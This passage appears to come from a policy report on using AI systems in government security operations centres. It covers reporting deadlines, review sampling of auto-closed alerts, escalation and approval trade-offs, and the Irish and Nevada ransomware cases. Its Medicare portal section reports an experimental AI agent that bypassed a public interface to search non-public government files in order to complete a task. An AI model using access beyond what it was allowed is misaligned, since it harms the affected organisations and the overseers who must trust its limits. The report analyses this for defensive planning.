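FISMA sets the seven-day limit for telling Congress, and CISA's notification guidelines set the one-hour limit. OMB adds duties for major incidents in guidance that it reissues most years, so an American agency should check the current memorandum before copying these figures into its plan.

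NIS2, the EU's main cyber security directive, covers central government bodies and some regional ones, but not those whose work is mainly defence, national security or law enforcement. Each member state writes the directive into its own law and may include local councils. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, which would change where an agency files.

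UK departmental staff will have to sign in to check the government's incident plan for deadlines. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require regulated organisations to send an initial notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller one within 72 hours. It was still a Bill in January 2026, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to hold government to "equivalent standards" through its action plan. Departments should check the Bill's progress and which of its duties are in force. The Bill would also cover larger companies that manage IT for others, so the contractor running a department's SOC at night could have its own legal deadline.

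One attack can trigger several of these deadlines. An EU agency that loses claimants' records may have to send a NIS2 warning within 24 hours and a data protection report within 72, to two different bodies. The AI system is well suited to listing the deadlines and reminding people of them, but each report still needs a named owner. Services Australia missed even the legal 30-day limit for assessing possible breaches in two successive years, and between July 2019 and June 2025 it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required time, according to IDM.

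### Whether an AI system's finding starts the clock

Canada's one-hour reporting limit runs from "initial detection", and software can detect an attack while nobody is watching. Starting the clock at every raw alert would be unreasonable, since nine in ten may be false. The plan requires reports of incidents, which it defines as events that have led to a compromise. An AI system that has traced a stolen password from the laptop to the file server has found evidence of a compromise, so on a plain reading the hour begins with that finding.

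The European rules depend on awareness, which is harder to attribute to software. The nearest official explanation of awareness is in the preamble to a 2024 regulation under NIS2 that covers cloud companies, managed security providers and similar firms. Under that explanation, a firm is aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred. The European Data Protection Board uses almost the same test for personal data breaches, and allows a short investigation first. Neither the preamble nor the Board's test settles whether an organisation is aware when an AI system makes the initial assessment and nobody reads it.

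Courts do not appear to have decided whether an AI system's finding can start a reporting deadline before anyone reads it. An agency could argue that it cannot, because only people can be certain, and the majority in *Pintarich* took a similar view of decisions. But the agency installed the system to make these assessments, and if unread findings never counted, it could postpone every deadline by leaving the queue unstaffed. This counterargument seems stronger when the finding is specific and well supported than when the system has produced only a high score. An agency would be unwise to plan on winning the dispute.

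The start time matters most when the limit is short. Suppose the AI system reports the stolen password at 2.10 a.m., the analyst opens the report at 2.50 and the duty manager confirms the attack at 3.30. A one-hour report is due at 3.10, 3.50 or 4.30, depending on which event starts the clock. On the strictest reading, the deadline passes twenty minutes before anyone has confirmed the attack. An eighty-minute difference hardly matters with a 24-hour limit, but a finding left unread over a weekend is more serious. If the AI system reports an attack at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 8 a.m. on Monday, the 24-hour limit may have passed 38 hours earlier, and only ten hours may remain of the 72-hour limit.

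The safest practice is to have the software record all three times and to count from the earliest. Someone should also assess every strongly supported finding within half an hour, day or night. The agency will then send some reports about attacks that never happened, and a central body that receives too many may read them less carefully. Canada's plan nonetheless advises departments that it is "better to over report than to under report".

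Using a contractor to run the SOC further complicates the timing. The European Data Protection Board generally regards an organisation as aware of a breach at a supplier once the supplier has told it. An agency should not rely on the delay before its SOC contractor reports a breach, because the contractor's analysts are monitoring on the agency's behalf. The contract should require them to tell the agency's duty manager at once.

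### Closing an alert means not escalating it

Closing an alert is a decision not to escalate, so when an AI system closes one, nobody rates its severity or considers a statutory report. The decision is easy to overlook because it looks like routine housekeeping. If a caseworker's laptop is taken offline by mistake, she will phone within minutes, but if the system wrongly closes an alert about it, neither she nor anyone else will notice.

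Automatic closure may still be better than leaving alerts unopened, as overloaded teams often do. But the agency needs a way to find wrongly closed alerts, and the usual method is for an analyst to review a random sample.

Small samples are poor at finding rare mistakes. Suppose the AI system closes 10,000 alerts a week and an analyst reviews 2% of them, or 200. The system also has a blind spot: five times a week, it closes an alert about a new kind of password theft. Each of those five has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

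1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

After ten weeks, the chance that the analysts have sampled a miss has risen to 64%, but by then the system has closed fifty real alerts. The 200 weekly reviews already take twenty hours, at six minutes each. To have a 90% chance of sampling a miss in the first week, the analysts would need to review about 37% of all closures, which would occupy about ten people full-time.

It is cheaper to sample unevenly. Suppose 400 of the weekly closures concern programs that read stored passwords.

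| What the analysts review each week | Reviews | Chance of sampling a miss among the password alerts | Chance if the misses are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of everything | 200 | 10% | 10% |
| Half the password alerts, nothing else | 200 | 97% | 0% |
| A quarter of the password alerts, 1% of the rest | 196 | 76% | 5% |

The third option is usually best because it concentrates on the alerts that would mean the most harm if they were real, and still gives the agency a small chance of finding a problem it had not thought of.

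Even if the analyst reviews 200 random closures and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 150 wrong closures a week. These calculations assume that she recognises wrong closures, which is more likely if she examines the evidence before reading the AI system's reason for closing the alert. Ordinary software should draw the sample, since the AI system could otherwise leave out the cases it handled badly.

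Attackers may try to get alerts about their activity closed. Naming a file "scheduled security test" might be enough if the system accepts filenames without verifying them. Reviewers should therefore sample a larger share of closures that relied on text from the suspect machine.

Two further rules catch mistakes that sampling would miss. First, the AI system should not be able to close certain alerts, such as those involving privileged accounts or the payment system. Second, when analysts confirm an attack, they should reopen every alert from the previous month that involved the same machine or account. If the AI system accurately described the attack three weeks earlier and then closed the alert, the agency would have to explain to a regulator why its reporting deadline did not start then.

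### Letting anyone escalate without flooding senior staff

In many serious incidents, the first person to notice is junior and unsure what they are seeing. A sensible rule is that anyone may escalate and nobody may block it. If the duty manager thinks an alert is harmless and the analyst disagrees, the analyst may ring the incident commander. The manager can add her view but cannot stop the call. The rule covers only escalation inside the agency, so it doesn't allow an analyst to brief a minister or a journalist.

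Limits on escalation should apply to AI systems rather than analysts, because software can generate so many calls that senior staff could stop listening. If each of twelve analysts makes one needless call a month and each call takes fifteen minutes, the duty managers lose three hours a month between them. An AI system that escalates just 1% of 10,000 weekly alerts to them would take up 25 hours a week, at the same fifteen minutes each.

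The AI system can be allowed to put any number of alerts in the shift analyst's queue but to telephone senior staff only a limited number of times. The benefits agency might allow it three calls a night to the duty manager, with related alerts combined into one call. After the third call, it sends a single message that more alerts are waiting, and the shift analysts decide which of them justify another call. An attacker could use up the limit by setting off three decoys, so alerts about the payment system and privileged accounts should not count towards it.

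The person who receives an escalation may lower its severity if they give a reason, but should not be able to delete it. If nine in ten of the AI system's escalations turn out to be needless, the agency should tighten the conditions that trigger them. An analyst with the same record probably needs training, but should still be allowed to escalate.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where Services Australia publishes figures on the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to OpenAI's account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises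 to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model struggled to find the figure, discovered a way past the public interface and searched internal files for the answer. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. All times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

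| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability and rates the incident "low"; it informs the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 p.m. and the portal goes offline at 6 p.m. |
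| 17 September | The agency's CISO briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI detected the breach in a review of old training runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The timeline includes no earlier alert from Services Australia's monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. About 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia.

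OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company has since accepted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He explained the choice of inbox by saying that staff saw a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. OpenAI now notifies the affected organisation before it fully understands what happened, and Kwon said it had told the New South Wales government about a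 later hack within 48 hours.

Services Australia also investigated before reporting, though for a much shorter time. Its team read the email on a Friday afternoon and told the Australian Signals Directorate the following Tuesday. Under a one-hour rule like Canada's, counted from when somebody read the email, the first report would have been due at 3.12 p.m. that Friday. The team had reason to be cautious, because the inbox attracts hoaxes, as the minister, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged. But an unconfirmed tip would have taken up only a few minutes of the directorate's time, and the directorate could have begun questioning OpenAI before the weekend. The Australian National Audit Office had earlier found that 82% of the main Commonwealth agencies reported having an incident response plan, but a plan does little to speed up reporting if it starts with an inbox that someone checks once a day.

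The "low" rating was reasonable for the harm to data, because the files contained aggregate statistics, but it was a poor guide to whom to tell. The incident was probably the first known case of an AI agent breaking into a government system by itself, but the CISO initially planned to raise it with the minister's office at a regular catch-up. An agency needs a list of reasons to inform its minister whatever the technical rating. The list might include a new kind of attack, a foreign company or government as the source, and an outsider who may publish first. By 18 September the minister's staff were worried that OpenAI would publish first.

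The case also shows how easily an early assurance can go out of date. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a submission to the minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, according to IT-Online, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A minister who had announced that no credentials were taken would have had to retract the claim. An AI system that drafts a briefing can make this mistake by shortening "OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed credentials" to "the model did not access credentials". Each claim in the draft should therefore keep its source and date, and the official who approves the draft should check for both.

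The Australian government has since moved towards making AI companies report such incidents. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date. Under the standards being drafted, companies would report to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). Companies that report in time may get some protection from penalties, but Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the length of the reporting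 period is unclear. The government hoped to introduce legislation by the end of 2026, but Information Age now gives 2027.

Sending each report to two places would have made the unread inbox much less important. It would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI found the incident, and a deadline for companies does not change how an agency acts once it has been told. There is also a gap in reporting to the police. Head Topics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Under Canada's plan, departments report cyber incidents directly to the police as well as to the Cyber Centre.

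The benefits agency could deal with much of this by treating an outsider's warning as an alert. The AI system would read messages in the public inbox as they arrive and put any that name one of the agency's systems in the shift analyst's queue. It could not discard the rest. It would treat the messages only as evidence, since anyone can write to the address. An email that arrived at 2.42 a.m. would then reach an analyst that night, and if it were a hoax, she would lose a few minutes checking it.

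## How much time approval costs, and when the delay is worth it

An analyst who reads a genuine warning at night may need permission to act on it, and the attacker can keep working while she waits. The delay may be worth it if it is short or if the approver often stops mistakes.

### Where the minutes go

Response time is the time it takes to triage the alert, reach an approver, brief them, wait for their decision, and carry out the action. An approval chain repeats the reaching, briefing and waiting for every person in it.

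Suppose the caseworker's laptop raises its password-theft alert at 2 a.m. The benefits agency's decision table lets the AI system isolate the laptop by itself while an analyst watches. The agency could instead have given the shift lead standing authority to isolate laptops, or required a four-person approval chain, in which the shift lead agrees and then rings the duty manager, the incident commander and the director of claims in turn. All the minutes below are assumptions, which an agency should replace with figures from its own records.

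| Step (assumed minutes) | Four-person chain | Shift lead with standing authority | Supervised action by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Reaching approvers | 24 (three people, 8 each) | 0 | 0 |
| Briefing them | 15 (5 each) | 0 | 0 |
| Deciding | 8 (four people, 2 each) | 2 | 0 |
| Executing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 58 | 13 | 2 |

The three officials at home account for 45 of the chain's 58 minutes, so faster software would save little time. If the AI system did the triage in one minute, the total would still be 49 minutes. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a prototype that gets from an alert to a ranked list of responses in about half a second. The tests used a small sample of login records and an artificial network of 50 nodes, so the speed is only indicative, but even a perfect version would not shorten the telephone calls.

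Calling everybody at once helps more. If the shift lead waits 12 minutes for the slowest official to join a single call, briefs all three in five minutes and gives them five more to confer, the total falls to 35 minutes. An agency that insists on four people should at least do this.

The 13-minute figure holds only if the shift lead opens the alert immediately. If she is busy with another case for 20 minutes, the laptop stays connected for 33. Supervised action avoids that delay because she checks the alert after the laptop has been isolated. She still spends 10 minutes on triage, and if the laptop is healthy she releases it at about 2:15 a.m., when the caseworker is probably asleep. Isolating a healthy laptop at 2 p.m. would interrupt the caseworker's work.

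### How fast attackers move

Security companies measure "breakout time", the time from an attacker's first access to their first move to another system (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal attacks at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. Salivio reports that this average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

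CrowdStrike sells software and services that stop such attacks, so it benefits when customers believe attackers are fast. Its figures also describe the intrusions it saw, which may differ from attacks on governments. And an average doesn't show how many attackers take hours.

Taken at face value, the figures are a strong argument against the approval chain. It isolates the laptop 29 minutes after the average attacker has moved to another machine, whereas the shift lead isolates it 16 minutes before. Both comparisons favour the defenders, because breakout time is measured from the attacker's first access and the agency's response time is measured from the alert. No option in the table would be fast enough to stop the attacker who broke out in 27 seconds.

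Breakout time also does not account for attacks that never need a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that persuades employees by telephone to give up their login details, then steals data from online services. In one case, the group began stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Isolating a laptop would not have stopped the theft, but ending the account's open sessions might have. Under the benefits agency's table, the AI system may already do that alone.

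Other attackers are slow. The attacker in the 2021 breach of Ireland's health service infected a workstation on 18 March and first broke into the organisation's servers on 7 May, fifty days later. If anyone had started an approval process at almost any point in those weeks, it would have been quick enough.

### Whether anyone answers

The chain's 58 minutes assume that all three officials pick up. Suppose that each answers within 15 minutes with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all three do so is:

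0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 99%

The same three people therefore make an unreliable approval chain but a very dependable list of alternates.

| Who has to answer within 15 minutes | Chance |
|---|---|
| One named official | 80% |
| All three officials | 51% |
| Any two of the three | 90% |
| Any one of the three | 99% |
| Two roles, each with one alternate | 92% |

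The last row resembles the agency's rule for shutting down the payment system. Without alternates, the chance of finding both officials would be 64%. The 92% holds only if the SOC rings all four people at the start. If it waits fifteen minutes for an answer before trying the alternates, the search can take half an hour.

It is hard to make an approval chain reliable through better on-call discipline, because each of the three officials would have to be reachable about 98% of the time for all three to answer on 95% of nights.

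People often fail to answer for a shared reason. Suppose that on 5% of nights an outage cuts off all three people's telephones at once. The chance of reaching all three falls from 51% to 49%, but the chance of reaching nobody rises from 0.8% to 5.8%. Independent ways to reach people therefore matter much more for a list of alternates, where any one person can approve, than for a rule that needs all three. Ireland's health service lost its email and networked telephones together during the 2021 attack. According to PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the health service also had no central list of staff contact details and no agreed backup channel.

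### A rule for acting first

Whether to act before asking for approval depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *h* the added harm from waiting if it is, *c* the harm from a wrongful isolation, and *r* the share of wrongful isolations that an approver would catch.

If the SOC acts first, it loses something only when the system was healthy, so its average loss is:

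(1 − *p*) × *c*

If it asks first, it suffers the harm of waiting whenever the attack is real. It also still isolates the healthy systems that the approver fails to spot:

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *c*

The mistakes that the approver would miss happen either way, so they cancel out. The SOC should act first when:

*p* × *h* > *r* × (1 − *p*) × *c*

The left side is the harm that speed prevents, and the right side is the harm that the approver prevents. Solving for *p* gives a threshold, and the SOC should act first whenever the chance of a real attack is above it:

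*p* > (*r* × *c*) / (*r* × *c* + *h*)

Let the cost of wrongly isolating one laptop be 1, and suppose that waiting while an attacker uses the laptop does 20 times as much harm. Wrongly shutting down the payment system costs 500, and waiting during a real attack on it costs 200. With a perfect approver, so that *r* = 1, the thresholds are:

Laptop: 1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 5%

Payment system: 500 / (500 + 200) ≈ 71%

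The earlier detector's alerts were right only 9% of the time, but that is still above the laptop threshold. Acting before approval on its 99 real alerts avoids 99 × 20 = 1,980 units of harm, while doing so on its 999 false alerts causes 999 units. The same alerts fall far short of justifying a payment shutdown.

Thresholds fall when approvers catch fewer mistakes.

| Share of wrongful isolations caught (*r*) | Laptop threshold | Payment system threshold |
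|---|---|---|
| All | 4.8% | 71% |
| Half | 2.4% | 56% |
| One in five | 1.0% | 33% |
| 8 in 60 | 0.7% | 25% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row describes the overloaded duty manager who checked only eight of her sixty recommendations. The threshold is low there only because she would have approved most wrongful shutdowns anyway, so the agency loses little by not asking her. That is why the row appears to permit an automatic payment shutdown when the odds are three to one that nothing is wrong. The agency would do better to give her fewer decisions and more time for each than to automate the shutdown, since *r* depends on whether approvers examine the evidence.

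Roy and Singh rank responses by a score equal to 0.7 times how well an action contains the attack, minus 0.3 times its effect on the business. In their example, isolating a finance workstation scores 0.599 and disabling the user's account scores 0.498. The score helps to choose between the two, but it cannot be used to decide whether to act before asking, because that also depends on the chance of a false alarm and the harm from waiting, which the formula leaves out. In their design, a separate check sends responses with a high projected impact to an analyst.

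### Shorter waits change the answer

The harm from waiting depends on the length of the wait. Suppose an attacker who reaches the file server from the laptop would do 40 units of harm, and the chance of getting there is one in two during the 58-minute chain but one in ten during the shift lead's 13 minutes. Then *h* is 20 with the chain and 4 with the shift lead, and the laptop threshold rises from about 5% with the chain to 20% with the shift lead.

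An AI system acting on the 9% detector should therefore isolate the laptop first if approval has to pass through four people, but ask first if a shift lead can answer in 13 minutes. An agency can reduce wrongful isolations by making approval faster, as well as by restricting the AI system.

A milder action can also reduce the harm of waiting. If there is an 80% chance that someone is attacking the payment system, the expected harm is 0.8 × 200 = 160 from asking first and 0.2 × 500 = 100 from shutting it down first. The rule therefore favours an immediate shutdown, but under the agency's table the SOC must wait if it cannot reach the required officials. Holding the 5 a.m. payment file until 4.45 largely removes this conflict. If the hold reduces the harm of waiting to 20, the threshold for an immediate shutdown rises to 96%, and the SOC can keep trying to reach the officials. The harm rises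 sharply again after 4.45, so someone needs to decide by then.

### What the rule leaves out

Approvers sometimes refuse to contain a real attack, and the rule assumes that they never do. Suppose an approver wrongly refuses 5% of the time, and an uncontained attack on the payment system does 2,000 units of harm. The average harm from asking first during a real attack becomes:

0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 290

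The payment threshold falls from 71% to 63%. Acting first does not remove this error entirely, because a later reviewer can wrongly release an infected laptop.

Approval also takes up officials' time. In the four-person chain, the three officials at home each spend seven minutes on the briefing and the decision, or 21 minutes in total. For the 1,098 alerts in the detector example, that comes to about 384 hours of senior officials' time, mostly to release healthy laptops. Lost sleep may also affect decisions, as an incident commander whom the SOC has woken four times may judge the fifth case badly.

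The rule leaves out some reasons to wait for approval. It treats each alert separately, but losing 500 laptops at once would harm claimants much more than 500 separate mistakes spread over a year. The hourly limit in the agency's table handles this better than any adjustment to *p*. The rule also allows an approver only to agree or refuse, although she might suggest something less drastic than the AI system proposed.

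An attack on the payment system might mostly hurt the agency's finances, while a shutdown mostly hurts claimants who live from one payment to the next. Adding the two losses together assumes that the agency can fairly trade one for the other. The service owner should therefore help set *h* and *c*. Where the law requires an official to decide, the SOC must ask for approval regardless of the calculation.

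Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the rule still helps when large errors in them would not change the conclusion. If *h* for the laptop were 5 instead of 20, the threshold would be 17%, and a detector that is right half the time would still be well above it. Payment decisions are more sensitive, because halving *h* raises the threshold from 71% to 83%, and few alerts are reliable enough for an agency to tell 71% from 83%.

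### Ireland's health service, 2021

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer system at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) and demanded a ransom. The HSE provides the country's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 devices. PwC recorded the times of enough events to work out how long each part of the delay lasted.

The HSE had warnings for weeks. On 31 March, antivirus software on the first infected workstation detected two tools that ransomware groups often use, but the HSE had set the software to monitor, not block. On 7 May it detected one of the tools on six servers. The HSE did not notice until its security supplier emailed on 12 May. The supplier emailed again on 13 May, when at least 16 systems had unhandled alerts. The HSE's security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. A hospital also reported suspicious activity coming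 from the HSE, which investigated and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source.

Approval caused none of this delay. Nobody had declared an incident, so there was no containment decision for a senior official to approve. PwC attributed the failure to a lack of security expertise and of any process for responding to such alerts. Ireland's Department of Health and the hospital that had raised the alarm both acted on their own detections. The hospital reset passwords for 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings, and the department installed software that blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. PwC judged that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded similarly.

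The ransomware started running at about 1 a.m. The first report from a hospital reached the HSE's service desk at 2.50. At 4.41 the HSE invoked its critical incident process, and at 5.10 its network and infrastructure specialists held a call and decided to cut all connections to the national health network. Of the roughly 250 minutes from the start of the attack to that call, 110 passed before anyone reported a problem and another 111 before the HSE treated it as a critical incident. Assembling the specialists took the other 29 minutes. The chief executive told the board at about 6 a.m., after the decision, so a quicker approval could have saved half an hour at most.

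Before 10 a.m., the chief operating officer and the chief information officer also decided to switch off the HSE's servers. Their authority over the hospitals was less clear. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) explains that voluntary hospitals are separate legal entities. PwC found no clear division of decision-making between the HSE, the hospitals and the community health organisations. The office of the chief information officer told all of them to power down and wait.

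The harm caused by the shutdown itself is hard to separate from the harm caused by the ransomware. The technology news site The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy, but both the ransomware and the response to it contributed. PwC's review attributes the loss of email to encryption in one passage and to the shutdown in another. Investigators found encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. Even allowing for machines they missed, the shutdown probably disabled tens of thousands of devices that had not been encrypted, though many would have been of little use without the encrypted servers.

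One hospital's experience comes closer to showing how much time approval adds. The hospital hired an outside firm, which confirmed that the ransomware had not affected its systems. It decided for itself to reconnect, which allowed it to restore critical radiotherapy within the first week. The hospital appears to have been wrongly isolated, and to have shortened that isolation by making the decision locally. However, PwC's own timeline lists the hospital among those where the attacker ran the ransomware, so it may have been partly infected.

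PwC still considered a full shutdown the most pragmatic choice. The network was so open that the HSE could not realistically have disconnected only part of it, and nobody had planned or rehearsed doing so. Under the rule, *p* was close to 1 by 5 a.m. and the harm from waiting was growing by the minute, so acting before getting approval was right despite the great disruption. If the network had had internal barriers, the HSE could have acted with much less disruption.

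### Nevada, 2025

Early on 24 August 2025, ransomware took down systems across Nevada's state government. According to the state's after-action report, the attack had begun on 14 May, when a state employee downloaded a fake version of an administration tool, which installed a backdoor into the network. Security software quarantined the fake tool in late June, but the backdoor survived, and the attacker used it over the following weeks to reach more important servers.

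The quarantine was the kind of automatic containment that a decision table might readily allow. It worked as designed but didn't end the intrusion. Something similar happened at another Irish hospital in 2021, where a supplier advised that the risk was low because antivirus software had already dealt with the threat. After software contains a threat, somebody still has to ask how the attacker got in and whether anything else remains. The AI system should therefore open an investigation whenever it isolates or quarantines something because of malware that can create another way in.

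Nevada isolated affected systems only after the ransomware had run. Staff noticed the outage at about 1.50 a.m., roughly twenty minutes after the encryption began. The Governor's Technology Office led the technical response. It ran the central systems and worked around the clock, so it was well placed to disconnect systems quickly, but it is unclear which official gave the order or whether that person needed approval. By then a faster order could only have limited the damage, and the better opportunity to act had come in June.

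Nevada paused in-person services on Monday 25 August and warned of disruption to websites and office telephones, though emergency calls still worked, according to the Governor's Office's *State Of Nevada Adjusts In-Person Services Today While Network Recovery Continues* (2025). People could not get driving licences, employers could not run background checks on new staff, and some state workers went on paid leave, according to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. The state took nearly a month to recover fully.

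The published costs cover the response. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report* lists 4,212 hours of overtime, worth about $211,000 in wages, and $1.3 million for contractors, which the state's insurance paid. An outside security executive told the paper that the total sounded low and might leave out the economic cost of the state's systems being down for so long. As in Ireland, no figure separates the cost of the systems the attacker disabled from the cost of those officials switched off, so any estimate of *c* from these cases would be a guess.

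In both cases, the decisive delays came from alerts that nobody understood or followed up, rather than from waiting for approval. Faster authorisation would have helped only if someone had recognised the attack. An agency with a backlog of unread alerts should therefore probably deal with that before it removes approval requirements.

### Approval of software changes

The best-known evidence on the drawbacks of outside approval comes from software development. DORA, a Google-owned research programme, surveys people who build and run software. Its 2019 report found that teams that needed a change advisory board, senior manager or other outside body to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. The report found no evidence that more formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

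Part of the first finding is almost guaranteed, because approval takes time and DORA's measure of performance includes how quickly a change reaches users. The second finding is more informative, since reducing failures is the main reason for outside approval. But it comes from a survey, and teams with riskier systems may have adopted more approval, which would hide some of its benefit.

DORA's 2023 report found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher software delivery performance. This fits the idea that an agency should try to shorten a check before abolishing it. However, it is not another test of outside approval, because code review usually takes place inside the team.

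Delay is usually more harmful when isolating a laptop than when releasing software, because an attacker keeps going while the SOC waits, whereas a software team can usually postpone a change until Monday. But approval may also be more useful. A change advisory board often reviews work by people who know the system much better than it does, whereas a service owner who knows that the payment file goes out at 5 a.m. has information the SOC lacks. The *r* of a well-chosen approver could therefore be much higher than that of a board.

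### Work piling up at human review

The 58-minute chain covers a single incident. If an AI system proposes actions faster than people can check them, each proposal must also wait for earlier ones to be checked.

A 2026 pilot in British government shows the conditions for such a queue. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which teams used AI models to search public government code for security weaknesses. Over a month, nine organisations produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 per finding. By the time the case study appeared, they had fixed all the critical weaknesses and had no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

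Human review remained the bottleneck. The UK Government concluded that AI agents produce possible findings "far faster than humans can validate them", and that weak review shifts the burden on to already stretched security teams. One team passed each body of code through six AI stages, each challenging the one before. A person then checked every line, confirmed whether any weakness was exposed and dealt with the false alarms.

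The case study gives no figures for the backlog or the waiting time. If validating a finding took two hours, which is only a guess, 407 findings would need 814 hours of work, or more than 100 working days. The pilot also had more time for checks than a SOC does, because it was looking for weaknesses in code, and a slow check did not leave a known intruder active in a network.

Suppose the benefits agency's AI system proposes 12 containment actions an hour during a busy night and the duty manager can check 10. The queue grows by two an hour, so after a twelve-hour shift 24 proposals are waiting, and a new one will wait 2 hours and 24 minutes before she looks at it. A second approver would clear the queue if each could approve proposals alone, because together they could check 20 an hour, but would not shorten it if both had to agree on every proposal.

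The teams in the pilot reduced the load by choosing carefully what to scan and filtering out low-confidence findings before anyone saw them. In a SOC, filtering out a proposal carries the same risk as closing an alert automatically. Grouping related proposals is safer. If nine of the twelve proposals concern laptops infected by the same email, the duty manager can examine the evidence for the email once and then check the laptops for exceptions.

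### No direct test of the two arrangements

No published study appears to compare short delegation schemes with approval chains in government SOCs, on either speed or mistakes. The Ireland and Nevada cases had no comparison group, DORA studied software teams, and the British pilot did not vary who had to approve what. ITPro reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon believes organisational politics holds back automated defence more than technology does. His opinion is informed, but he offers no measurements of approval delays.

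A fair direct comparison would also be difficult to run. It would be unethical for an agency to randomly assign real attacks on its payment system to a slower approval chain, and agencies that choose short chains may already have better staff or simpler systems. Exercises avoid the ethical problem, but officials who expect a call during an exercise will probably answer faster than they would on an ordinary night.

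An agency can still collect the two numbers that matter most to its own decision. For each containment action, the SOC can record when each of the five steps finished, including any calls that nobody answered. It can also record whether the approver changed or refused the proposal, and whether the system later proved to be under attack. After a few months, the laptop rows will probably have enough cases to replace the assumed minutes and roughly estimate *r*. The payment system may go years without a case, so its row will still depend on exercises and judgment.

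## Whether approval makes anyone accountable

Many agencies would keep an approval step even if it never caught a mistake, because it gives them a signature to point to. When an isolation goes wrong, a minister, an auditor or a court will ask who decided. The signature identifies that person only if whoever signed could have decided otherwise.

### Four conditions

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes accountability as an obligation to give an account to a forum that can question and evaluate conduct. For a SOC decision, this means that a named person must explain it to someone entitled to ask, such as the CISO, the chief executive, the national auditor, a privacy regulator or a parliamentary committee. The named person must have had the authority to make the decision, the information it needed and a real chance to refuse.

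The duty manager who approved isolating sixty laptops after checking eight had the authority to do so, and the CISO can ask her to explain. But she had no time to learn anything about the other fifty-two except that the AI system had recommended isolating them, so she can explain those approvals only by saying that she trusted the system. Whoever gave her a queue too long to check should answer for them.

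Software design can also deprive managers of a real chance to refuse. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a paragraph of justification, a tired manager will tend to approve. Both should take the same effort, and the agency should ask for a reason either way.

### When four people sign

The main weakness of approval chains is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result.

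Suppose the benefits agency required four signatures to isolate an office's network segment, and all four signatories wrongly approved isolating its largest office on the last day for renewing a benefit. The shift lead relied on the AI system's summary, and the duty manager relied on the shift lead. The incident commander saw that two people had already agreed, and the director of claims assumed that three security staff would not ask without good reason. Each can give a reasonable explanation, but nobody checked whether the three machines reported as infected actually were.

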